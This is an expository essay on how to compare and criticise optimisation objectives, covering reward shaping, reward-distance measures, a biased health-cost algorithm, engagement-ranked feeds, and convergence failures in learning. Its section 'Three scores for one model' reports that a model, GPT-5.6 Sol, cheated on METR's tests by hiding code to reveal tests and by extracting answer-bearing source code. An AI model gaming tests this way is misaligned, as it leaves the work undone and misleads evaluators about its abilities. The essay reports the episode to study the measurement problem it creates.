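Some objectives look very different and never disagree. Suppose a robot starts at A and has to reach C, either directly or by way of B. Each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as it would have one step earlier. The designer now gives each state a number, called its potential and written Φ, and adds 0.9 × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward for each step. If the potentials are 4 for A, 10 for B and 0 for C, the rewards change as follows:

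| | Original | With potentials | With potentials, times 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step from A to C | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Step from A to B | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Step from B to C | 8 | −2 | −20 |
| Total for the direct route | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Total for the route through B | 7.2 | 3.2 | 32 |

The route through B is better in every column, even though the rewards for its steps differ. The original reward gives nothing for stepping to B and the most for leaving it, while the last column gives the most for stepping to B and penalises leaving. The robot gains 0.9 × 10 on entering B and loses 10 one step later, which is discounted to 0.9 × 10, so the two cancel. Only the loss of 4 for starting at A remains, and it is the same on both routes. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change which route is better either.

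A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each state. Bonuses derived from a potential never change which policies are best, and the parcel robot's bonus, gained on entering the lift and lost on leaving it, was of this kind. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) also proved that any other added reward can change the best policy in some environment. So a critic who finds a bonus that cannot be derived from a potential has found a difference that can change the best policy, though perhaps not where the robot will work.

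Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets the original rewards but starts with different guesses about how good each action is. So an engineer who prefers the middle column to the first is proposing a better starting point for the search, not another objective.

Two objectives can also rank every definite option alike and still differ. Suppose one planner scores three timetables 10, 9 and 0, and another scores them 10, 1 and 0. If they are offered a choice between the middle timetable and an even chance of the best or the worst, the first planner will prefer the timetable and the second will prefer the gamble, because the gamble's expected score is 5 for both. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that if two reward functions rank policies differently,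 and neither gives every policy the same score, then they rank some pair of policies in opposite ways, provided that random policies count. The practical question is whether anyone will ever have to choose between the policies in dispute.

### How far apart two rewards are

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that comparing two rewards by training an agent on each and watching what it does can mislead. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wanted, so nobody notices the fault until A is closed and the agent goes to C instead of B.

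The EPIC measure compares two rewards directly. It adjusts each step's reward by the average reward for steps that leave the states at either end, which cancels any potentials. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of steps, and computes the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only by potentials and scale, and 1 if they are opposites. In one small grid, the same path was best under both rewards as long as every step succeeded. If the robot might slip, a detour was worthwhile under one of them, because a slip could land the robot on a square with a 4-point penalty. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.27, while a test without slipping would have shown no difference.

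The measured distance between two rewards depends on the sample used to compare them. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the true one everywhere except near a remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal did. The distance between the two rewards was 0.017 on steps from random wandering and practically zero on an expert's routes, but 0.397 on a mixture of random and expert steps. Training on the altered reward led to an average score of −30.4 under the true one, compared with −5.2 for training on the true reward. A small distance is therefore reassuring only if the sample includes the places where an optimiser might go.

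STARC is a family of measures for a known environment. They also ignore differences that average out there. For example, paying 10 points for an action is equivalent to paying 20 if a coin then lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The distance is zero if and only if the two rewards rank all policies alike. Suppose d is the distance and someone switches to a policy that the second reward ranks at least as high as the old one. Skalse and colleagues prove that the loss, by the first reward, is at most

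U × d × (the gap between the best and worst policies under the first reward),

where U is a constant for the environment. They also prove that some switch of this kind loses at least L times the same quantity, for another positive constant L. A large distance therefore means that relying on the wrong reward could really do harm.

"STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The standard version of STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, against 0.778 for EPIC. STARC was less precise in a simulation where an arm had to reach a target and distances had to be estimated from samples. It gave a distance of about 0.9 for two equivalent rewards and about 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target, so the order was right but the distances meant little on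 their own.

Both distances are the same in either direction, so neither can tell a designer which reward to keep.

### Predicting cost or illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the American health-care algorithm that predicted cost, when the aim was to find medical need, unfavourably with a rival. It examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

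At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the algorithm nevertheless predicted costs equally well for both groups. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that it would therefore have passed a conventional test of validity. Such a test measures how well the score tracks cost, which is what the algorithm was given to predict.

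Obermeyer and his co-authors then trained new predictors with other targets. About 14% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black when the target was total cost, compared with about 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They also calculated what would happen if the hospital replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally sick. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

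These figures describe who would have qualified, and the calculations didn't change any patient's care. They also don't show how much the newly chosen patients would have benefited. Both objectives rely on hospitals' assumption that the people with the greatest needs gain the most from such programmes. If that assumption is wrong, hospitals should instead predict how much each patient would benefit.

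The number of recorded illnesses is also a proxy, since doctors diagnose only the patients they see, but this does little to defend the algorithm. If Black patients have less access to care, more of their illnesses probably go unrecorded, so the count would understate the gap. Signs of poorly controlled illness also indicated a gap.

### What people click on and what they ask for

The model of users with an impulsive and a reflective side showed how a company could mistake temptation for benefit, but it did not use real feeds. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets the platform would have shown each person, chosen by predicted engagement such as replies and retweets, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person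 followed. They then asked each person, for every tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The users liked the tweets the engagement ranking chose slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Its tweets also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24).

The researchers next built a feed from the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. It did best on stated preference, but this doesn't show that it was a better feed, because they had chosen the tweets by those ratings. Twitter's own experiments have a similar problem when used to defend engagement. The engagement ranking kept people on the platform for longer, but time on the platform is close to what the ranking already optimises for.

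Anger and hostility are more independent standards, and the rival feed had less of both, partly because it showed fewer tweets from people on the other side of politics. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Someone who thinks citizens should hear from their opponents could reasonably prefer the old ranking on this point. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, the feed contained much less of it without showing people more from their own side.

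Nobody used the new feed, and it drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had picked. The results are therefore a reason to test the feed properly, but they can't show how it would affect people's opinions over a year.

More recent evidence suggests a smaller change. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values those users said they held. Posts from accounts they followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the correlation for posts the algorithm promoted was −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

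Likes and reposts matched people's values better than replies did, perhaps because people often reply to posts that annoy them. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A critic could therefore propose keeping engagement as the objective but cutting the weight on replies. The evidence is thin, though. Epstein and colleagues recorded 961 engagements from 149 people, and only 6.8% (about 65) were replies. They also say that researchers still need to test whether replies cause the mismatch.

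### Three scores for one model

A rule for scoring a test is an objective if people use it to decide which model is best. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Sol often cheated. In some runs it hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the answer.

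| Treatment of a cheating run | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The choice also affects how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

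A firm that wants to hand work to the model has a good reason to count cheating as failure, because a trick that passes the tests leaves the job undone. That reason doesn't carry over to someone worried about what the model could do if it tried, because a run in which it cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, and counting it as a success may overestimate it. Excluding cheating runs avoids this choice, but it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

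METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. This was the right kind of evidence because it came from outside the three rules, although OpenAI supplied the other test scores.

### Aiming for good enough

Some critics would change the kind of objective instead of swapping one quantity for another. Simon's satisficing is the oldest such proposal. *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (Wierzbicki, 1980) extended it to several aims at once. In this model, a boss sets a target for each aim and the staff prepare a plan. If the staff can exceed the targets, they decide how to use the surplus. If they can't, they come as close as possible, and the boss can revise the targets. The staff never propose a plan if another would be better for one aim and no worse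 for the rest.

Setting targets can lead to a plan that no choice of weights would select. Suppose a council scores three transport plans for speed and clean air. The first scores 10 and 0, the second 0 and 10, and the third, a compromise, 4 and 4. With weight w on speed and 1 − w on clean air, the first two plans have weighted scores of 10w and 10(1 − w). At least one of these is 5 or more, so the compromise, which always scores 4, never wins. But if the council sets a target of 4 for each aim, and its staff maximise the smaller of the two surpluses, the compromise wins with 0, while the other plans each score −4.

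The staff are still maximising something, but the council can now express its wishes as levels of speed and clean air, which may be easier to discuss than weights. The council still has to explain why 4 is enough.

Another reason to stop short is that a proxy may fail when optimised hard. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposed choosing at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of the plans that people would ordinarily produce. This makes no plan more than ten times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary planning, however bad the proxy is. This bound gives little comfort if ordinary planning already carries a small risk of disaster.

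### Treating a reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that a machine should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. The designer wrote the function with certain situations in mind, and it may not be a useful guide to what she wants in other situations.

Suppose a robot's reward function subtracts 1 point for each square of dirt it crosses and 3 for each square of grass. The designer's maps contained no lava, so she left its penalty at zero. On a new map, the robot can cross five squares of lava or go around on 12 squares of dirt. If it optimises the reward as written, it crosses the lava because it loses no points there. But any penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour on the old maps, so the zero is no evidence that lava is safe. If the robot instead assigns equal probability to a penalty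 of 0 or 100 for each square of lava, crossing loses 250 points on average and the dirt route loses 12, so it goes around. In simulations with a similar set-up, a cautious robot that planned in this way avoided lava far more often than one that optimised its reward as written.

Someone still has to specify which penalties the robot should treat as plausible. If those for lava are only 0 and 2 per square, the average penalty for crossing is 5 and the robot crosses. A robot that is cautious about everything new would also refuse to cross harmless new paving.

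Uncertainty about the penalty for lava changes the robot's behaviour when it can ask what the penalty is. If it can't ask, it behaves just as it would with a fixed penalty of 50. Suppose it can find out the true penalty by giving up 1 point. Half the time it will learn that lava has no penalty and cross without losing more points, and half the time it will go around and lose 12. Asking therefore reduces its average loss from 12 points to 7, including the point for asking. With a fixed penalty of 50, it would have no reason to ask.

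### One number or several

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising a reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that gathers as much food as it can, for example, has to see, move, remember where it left its nuts and deal with other squirrels. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that agents should have a separate reward for each aim. They argued that a single total can't express some ways of balancing aims, and that an agent with separate rewards can adapt more easily when people change their priorities. They also worried that a powerful agent maximising a single reward would sacrifice whatever that reward left out.

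These papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Silver and his co-authors were mainly explaining how abilities arise, and even if their explanation is right for squirrels, it doesn't follow that we should build machines with one reward. On the other side, the council's compromise plan is a problem for weighted sums but not for single-number objectives in general, since the smaller of two surpluses is also a single number.

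The better argument for several rewards is that people can make the trade-off after seeing the options. A council that scores speed and clean air separately can look at all three plans before deciding how much each aim matters. If it had fixed the weights in advance, the optimiser would have discarded the compromise plan before anyone saw it. However, a machine that has to act without asking needs a rule for combining the scores, which someone must give it beforehand.

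### Rewarding only what is new

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley compared two ways of evolving robots to find their way through simulated mazes. One bred from the robots that finished closest to the exit. Their alternative, novelty search, ignored the exit and bred from the robots that finished furthest from where others had ended up. In the harder maze, breeding for closeness succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39. That maze had dead ends near the exit, so robots that got close were often stuck, while the real route began by leading away from the exit.

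This result depends on the space being limited. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, so that robots could keep finding new places outside, novelty search rarely succeeded and did not do significantly better than searching for the objective. In *When Novelty Is Not Enough* (2011), Giuseppe Cuccu and Faustino Gomez tried a task with many more possible behaviours. Selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for success, though combining the two could help.

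The researchers also judged both methods by whether a robot reached the exit. So the experiment is evidence against rewarding closeness to the exit as a way of getting the robot there, but not against the goal of reaching the exit. Engineers may similarly train a classifier on a smoother loss than the error rate they care about.

### The rival needs a justification too

Someone defending an objective can fairly respond to any of these proposals by asking what justifies the alternative. The passenger group has to explain why long waits matter more than average ones, and anyone who favours Milli's feed has to justify showing people less of the other side.

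Keeping the present objective is also a choice, and a critic only has to show that another objective would be better, not that it would be the best. Amartya Sen made a similar point about justice in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), where he noted that we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which is the tallest in the world.

Sometimes one objective leads to a worse result than another in every respect that anyone cares about. Suppose the bus company minimises the difference between scheduled and actual arrival times by making buses idle at stops, so that every journey takes exactly 50 minutes from door to door. Without the idling, journeys would take between 35 and 45 minutes and use less fuel. Everyone would arrive earlier every day, so the company would have to argue that punctuality is worth having for its own sake. This argument from dominance needs no weights, but it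 is rarely available because most objectives measure something that people want. It can't settle the choice between the first two timetables, for instance, since the shorter average wait under timetable 1 is a real advantage.

When neither result dominates, several standards may still agree. In the hospital, both recorded illnesses and signs of poorly controlled disease showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, so a defender would have to explain away both. Standards can also agree on only part of a question. All three ways of treating Sol's cheating support the claim that Sol can do many tasks that take a person an hour or two, but they give different answers about whether Sol beats Mythos. Agreement is stronger evidence when the standards could be wrong for different reasons, so three measures taken from the same billing records would be little better than one.

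A rival objective is even harder to reject when it serves one's own purpose better. Platforms mostly want people to keep coming back, and Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. If that holds for a particular platform, its managers have a reason to use the surveys even if they don't care about anger or hostility.

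The hospital's programme existed to help patients with complex needs, so its managers could hardly ask why need should matter. They could dispute whether a count of illnesses measures need, but that is a question of evidence. Even if they said the programme was meant to save money, they should have predicted the costs that better care could avoid, such as those of emergency visits, rather than total cost. When Obermeyer and colleagues tried that target, the highest-risk group again included more Black patients than it did with total cost as the target.

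## When a fault in the objective keeps learning from converging

Comparing objectives by their results requires learners to converge, and some never do. Their parameters grow without limit, or they cycle through the same strategies. A critic may then blame the objective, which is fair if every learner would fail to converge on it, for example because no option is best, but not if a smaller step size would fix the problem. The failure may also be harmless, because nobody may use the quantity that doesn't converge.

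### A score with no maximum

Suppose a researcher has a list of people's heights and suspects that they come from two groups. She can model the heights as a mixture of two normal (bell-shaped) curves, each with its own centre, width and share of the people. The usual objective is the likelihood, which is the product of the mixture's densities at each person's height.

She can make the likelihood as large as she likes. A normal curve of width σ has a density of about 0.4/σ at its centre. She can use one wide curve to cover everybody, centre the other exactly on one person's height and then shrink it:

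| Width of the narrow curve | Its density at that person's height |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.01 | 39.9 |
| 0.001 | 399 |

The wide curve keeps the density at every other height above a fixed level, so each time she makes the narrow curve ten times narrower, the likelihood becomes nearly ten times larger. The maximum likelihood estimate therefore does not exist (Tanaka, 2007, *Strong consistency of the maximum likelihood estimator for finite mixtures*). A single curve doesn't have this problem. If its width is 0.1 and it is centred on one of two points that are 1 apart, its density at the other point is less than 10⁻²¹, which makes the product of the two densities tiny.

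The usual fitting method, EM, raises the likelihood a little at each step. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) cites a proof that once EM gets close to a solution with a collapsed curve, it converges to it extremely fast. *Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture* shows such a collapse in a fit of ten curves to two-dimensional data, and notes that collapses are more common with more dimensions and less common with more data.

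This is good evidence against the objective, because a better optimiser would only find the collapse sooner, and a curve of zero width on one person's height doesn't describe a group of people. Kiefer proved in 1978 that the likelihood also has a local maximum, a peak higher than everything near it, which gets closer to the truth as the data grow. Someone could use this result to defend the objective. But there can be several local maxima, and some are misleading fits with a very narrow curve and a high likelihood. A researcher who rejects these in favour of a fit with a lower likelihood can no longer defend her choice by saying that it has the highest likelihood.

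In 1985 Richard Hathaway proposed limiting how many times narrower one curve may be than another, for example to a hundred. The wide curve then has to shrink if the narrow one shrinks to nothing. If the list contains more distinct heights than there are curves, some heights then have almost no density, so the likelihood falls. Tanaka instead subtracts a penalty that grows as the widths become more unequal, and proves that the estimate approaches the truth as the data grow. Either change gives the objective a maximum, but the researcher has to justify the limit or the penalty.

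The limited precision of her ruler may give her a reason to change the objective, which treated each height as exact even though no measurement is. If she measured to the nearest centimetre, "170" means somewhere between 169.5 and 170.5, and she can score a mixture by the probability it gives to that range instead of the density at exactly 170. A probability can't be more than 1, so narrowing a curve can no longer raise the score without limit.

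### Weights that grow while the answer settles

Logistic regression also lacks a best setting for some data, but the consequences can be much milder. Suppose two students who revised for 1 and 2 hours failed an exam, and two who revised for 4 and 7 hours passed. The model gives a student who revised for x hours a chance of passing of

1/(1 + e^(−w(x − c))),

where c is a cut-off and w sets how sharply the chance rises around it. The learner minimises a loss that is small when the model gives a high probability to what happened. Any cut-off between 2 and 4 separates the passes from the failures, and raising w then makes every prediction more confident and more nearly right. The loss gets closer and closer to zero without reaching it, so w grows forever.

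Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the dividing line still settles. It approaches the line with the widest gap to the nearest points on either side, which here is a cut-off of 3 hours. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the weights as diverging in size while converging in direction.

A teacher who only wants to know which students to help can use the cut-off and ignore the growth in w. The growth matters if she wants to tell a student his chances of passing. With the cut-off at 3, the predicted chance after 4 hours of revision is 73% if w is 1, 99.3% if w is 5 and 99.995% if w is 10. She shouldn't use this objective to estimate those chances, because four exam results are too little evidence for a prediction of 99.995%. Adding a small multiple of w² to the loss gives w a finite best value.

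Soudry and colleagues also found that the line approaches its limit very slowly, so more training can improve it even after the model classifies every example correctly. Meanwhile, the loss on new data may rise, because a wrong prediction adds more to the loss when the model is more confident in it. A teacher who stopped training as soon as that loss rose might get better probabilities but a worse cut-off.

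### Strategies that beat each other in a circle

In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to rock is paper, to paper is scissors, and to scissors is rock. Two learners who keep switching to the best response will cycle through the three moves forever. If their objective is to find the move that beats all the others, they can't meet it, because no such move exists.

We can instead ask for the mixture of moves that loses least to an opponent who knows it. Suppose you play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1. On average your opponent gains:

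- r − s by playing paper
- p − r by playing scissors
- s − p by playing rock

Your opponent's average payoffs from the three moves add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and your opponent can win on average by playing that move. They are all zero only if you play each move a third of the time, so the new objective has exactly one solution. Some learners still circle this mixture without approaching it, but that is a fault in how they update.

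Trained systems can form such circles too. In 2019 Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*. They trained a league of programs against one another and counted more than 3 million circles of three in which each program won at least 70% of its games against the next. A program trained only against the latest opponent could have gone round these circles without improving, so the league's main programs also trained against many earlier ones. The least exploitable mixture of programs gave most of its weight to recent ones, which suggests that training made progress despite the circles.

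Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program that beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in more than 97% of games. Amateurs, who are all far weaker than KataGo, could beat the new program. KataGo's record against people was therefore a poor guide to how often a specialised opponent could beat it.

Some researchers now use the least exploitable mixture to train chatbots, because a reward model can't represent a circle in people's preferences. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) writes the alternative as

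π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′),

where π and π′ are policies for answering and P is the probability that a person prefers the answer from π. In words, the developer looks for the policy with the best win rate against its most difficult rival. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees that one exists if policies can randomise among a finite number of answers.

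*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces this approach to Wang and colleagues (2023). Munos and colleagues then developed it in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), adding a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same kind of objective to diffusion models, which are often used to generate images.

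The new objective can change the answer even when preferences don't form a circle. When three people ranked the answers A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A, the reward model scored B highest. Under the new objective, the best policy is to always give A, because A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. Removing C would not change that policy. For Condorcet's three voters, whose preferences do form a circle, the best policy is to give each answer a third of the time.

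This makes the training problem solvable, but people still disagree. Whichever answer one of Condorcet's voters receives, two of the three voters would have preferred the same alternative. Choosing A for the five people also means siding with the majority against the two who rank A last, so a developer who switches to this objective still has to justify a voting rule.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

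Suppose a music site predicts how many thousand plays each song will get and recommends the songs with high predictions. A song with a prediction of θ then gets 10 + eθ thousand plays on average, where e measures the effect of the recommendation. The site starts with a prediction of 0 and retrains after each round on the latest data. To minimise squared error, it sets the next prediction to the latest average:

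| Round | e = 0.5 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 25 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 81.25 |
| Later | Approaches 20 | Grows without limit |

A prediction is a fixed point if it comes true once the site acts on it, so θ = 10 + eθ. If e is 0.5, the fixed point is 20, and each round halves the distance to it. If e is 1.5, the fixed point is −20, but each round multiplies the distance by 1.5, so the site gets there only if it starts there. Since a song can't have a negative number of plays, the predictions would grow each round, and in practice they would stop growing when the site ran out of listeners.

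Each round, the site finds the best prediction for the data it has. The trouble is that its objective treats those data as if they would stay the same when the prediction changes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the general theory in *Performative Prediction*. They call a model stable if it is the best model for the data that result from using it, and prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

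ε < γ/β.

Here ε bounds how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit, γ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β bounds how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the limit is 1, and ε is the site's e. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees nothing if one of its conditions fails, though retraining may still converge.

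The site could also reduce how much its predictions affect its data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining can converge under a stronger effect if part of the data doesn't depend on the model. Suppose half the site's data come from listeners who never see recommendations and who play each song 10 thousand times on average. With e at 1.5, the next prediction is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (10 + 1.5θ), or 10 + 0.75θ, and retraining settles at 40.

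Sometimes no fixed point exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a mathematical case, and a more familiar one would be a navigation app that tells drivers whether a bridge will be jammed. If the app says the bridge will be clear, everyone takes it and it jams, but if the app says it will be jammed, everyone stays away and it is clear. The app can avoid this by announcing the chance of a jam instead. Some chance between 0 and 100% will then be correct, provided that drivers respond gradually to changes in the announced chance.

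### Minimising the error that results

Perdomo and colleagues also define an objective, the performative risk, that scores each model on the data that would result from using it. For the music site with e at 1.5, the average outcome exceeds the prediction by 10 + 0.5θ. Since predictions can't be negative, the error is smallest at θ = 0. The objective now has a minimum, but there the site predicts that nobody will play the song, recommends it as little as possible, and is wrong by 10 thousand plays each time.

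A bank can have a similar problem without any runaway growth. Suppose it gives applicants a score for their chance of repaying a loan. If everyone's score were 50%, then 70% of those with steady jobs would repay, and 30% of the others. Better scores lead to better terms, so each 10 points above or below 50% moves the chance of repaying by 2 points in the same direction. These numbers fit a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues, with half the applicants in each group:

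| | Steady jobs: score | Steady jobs: repay | Others: score | Others: repay | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Lowest performative risk | 83% | 77% | 17% | 23% | 0.183 |

The scores in the second row are wrong for both groups, yet the average error is lower. By exaggerating the difference between the groups, the bank increases the actual difference, which makes individual repayments easier to predict. As a result, people without steady jobs get worse terms and default more often. A bank that wants scores that match each group's repayment rate should prefer the stable model. If it wants more people to repay, neither model's objective is right.

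Convergence isn't evidence that an objective is good, either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk. Suppose a bus company runs n buses at a total cost of n²/2 pounds an hour. People rely more on a frequent service, so each bus earns 0.8n pounds an hour. With 10 buses, each earns £8. If the company treats that £8 as fixed, its profit is 8n − n²/2, which is highest with 8 buses. But with 8 buses each earns only £6.40, so the company cuts the service to an average of 6.4 buses, and continues cutting towards zero. Its profit falls from £30 an hour to £19.20, then £12.29 and eventually nothing. If the company had accounted for the effect of its timetable on demand, it would have kept all 10 buses.

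### Equilibria that learners may not reach

A Nash equilibrium of a game is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only her own. In 1950 John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and moves has at least one, if players can randomise. Economists often use the equilibrium to predict what players will do. A common reply to the objection that equilibria are hard to compute is that players will eventually reach one by learning.

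*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) recounts how Lloyd Shapley undermined this defence in 1964. He found a game, similar to rock-paper-scissors, in which players who always choose the best response to their opponents' past play never approach the only equilibrium. His example concerned one way of learning, so people could still hope that a better one would converge.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) went much further in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*. They call a learning rule uncoupled if each player's adjustments depend on her own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not on other players' payoffs. They prove that no smooth uncoupled rule is sure to lead to equilibrium in every game, even if the games are limited to those with only one equilibrium. One of their proofs uses a game by James Jordan. Three players sit in a circle and choose heads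 or tails, and each wants to differ from the next player. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses heads half the time.

1. Suppose a rule always leads to equilibrium. Change the third player's payoffs slightly, so that in the new equilibrium the first player chooses heads 51% of the time and the others still choose it 50% of the time. The rule has to leave the players there.
2. The first player's own payoffs haven't changed, so an uncoupled rule can't tell her which game she is in. In the original game too, she must stay at 51% while the others are at 50%.
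3. The same applies to any small departure by any player. So nobody corrects her own departures directly.
4. The players may still react to each other. But the mathematics of such systems implies that if nobody corrects herself, departures can't shrink in every direction at once. The equilibrium therefore doesn't attract every strategy near it, which contradicts the assumption.

Hart and Mas-Colell blame the failure to converge on how little players know, and don't conclude that equilibrium is a bad target. They point out that players who know everyone's strategies and their own payoffs have enough information to be in equilibrium, but may not have enough to reach one. Their later paper *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006) shows that, despite this limit, if a game has an equilibrium without randomising, players can find it by experimenting at random and remembering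 the last two rounds. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that carrying extra information forward from earlier play doesn't always help. For any randomised equilibrium, some rule of this kind can stabilise it, but every such rule fails in some other game.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) drop the limit on knowledge in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*. They consider any rule that moves players continuously and without randomness from their current strategies, and that keeps them in place at an equilibrium. They define convergence to mean that some quantity always falls until the players reach an equilibrium, and has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other. They prove that for one game with two players and three moves each, no such rule converges in this sense.

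The equilibria of that game form a closed loop. A rule that satisfied the definition would move the whole space of strategies into a thin band around the loop. That is impossible because the band has a hole and the space of strategies doesn't, just as you can't slide every point of a drumskin to the rim without tearing it.

Milionis and colleagues infer that the Nash equilibrium does not fully describe how players may behave in the long run. An earlier version of their paper, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), ends with the claim that "Nash equilibria are not enough". Milionis and colleagues also extend the result to approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. The extended result covers a range of similar games, but it assumes that players stop at every approximate equilibrium.

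The theorem doesn't establish that players in the game with the loop can never reach an equilibrium. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that a trivial rule, choosing one equilibrium in advance and heading straight for it, reaches an equilibrium in every game from every starting point. In the game with the loop, this rule fails only the stricter definition, which requires the falling quantity to be equal all the way round the loop. The stricter definition has a purpose, since it excludes rules under which small disturbances could push players from one equilibrium to another and back again.

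Nobody would learn by the trivial rule, because following it requires already knowing an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues therefore think the real obstacle is computation. They conjecture that if some rule always reached equilibrium and each of its steps was quick to compute, equilibria could also be found quickly, which most computer scientists doubt. They prove this for rules that, like the trivial one, head straight for one fixed equilibrium. For rules whose progress towards equilibrium is also quick to measure, they prove the weaker result that if such a rule existed, finding equilibria would belong to a smaller class of problems than most researchers believe it does. They explain why a general proof may be hard to find, but still conclude that their results make the Nash equilibrium "even less attractive".

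### Predictions and standards

How much these results count against the Nash equilibrium depends on what it is used for. An economist who predicts that firms will end up at an equilibrium needs to explain how they get there. According to *Agentic Markets* (2025), if selfish learners reached equilibrium without knowing each other's payoffs, that would be a strong reason to believe the prediction. If they don't, the economist loses that reason and should look at what the learners do instead.

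Someone who uses the equilibrium as a standard can reply that a standard may be right even if no learner reaches it. The shortest delivery tour through a thousand towns is still the shortest if no computer can find it in time, and a firm can use it to define how far its own tour falls short. Similarly, an agreement that gives someone a reason to break it is unstable, whether or not anybody knows how to find a better one. The impossibility results are also about rules that have to work in every game, so they don't count against the even mixture in rock-paper-scissors, which learners can reach and which protects a player against any opponent.

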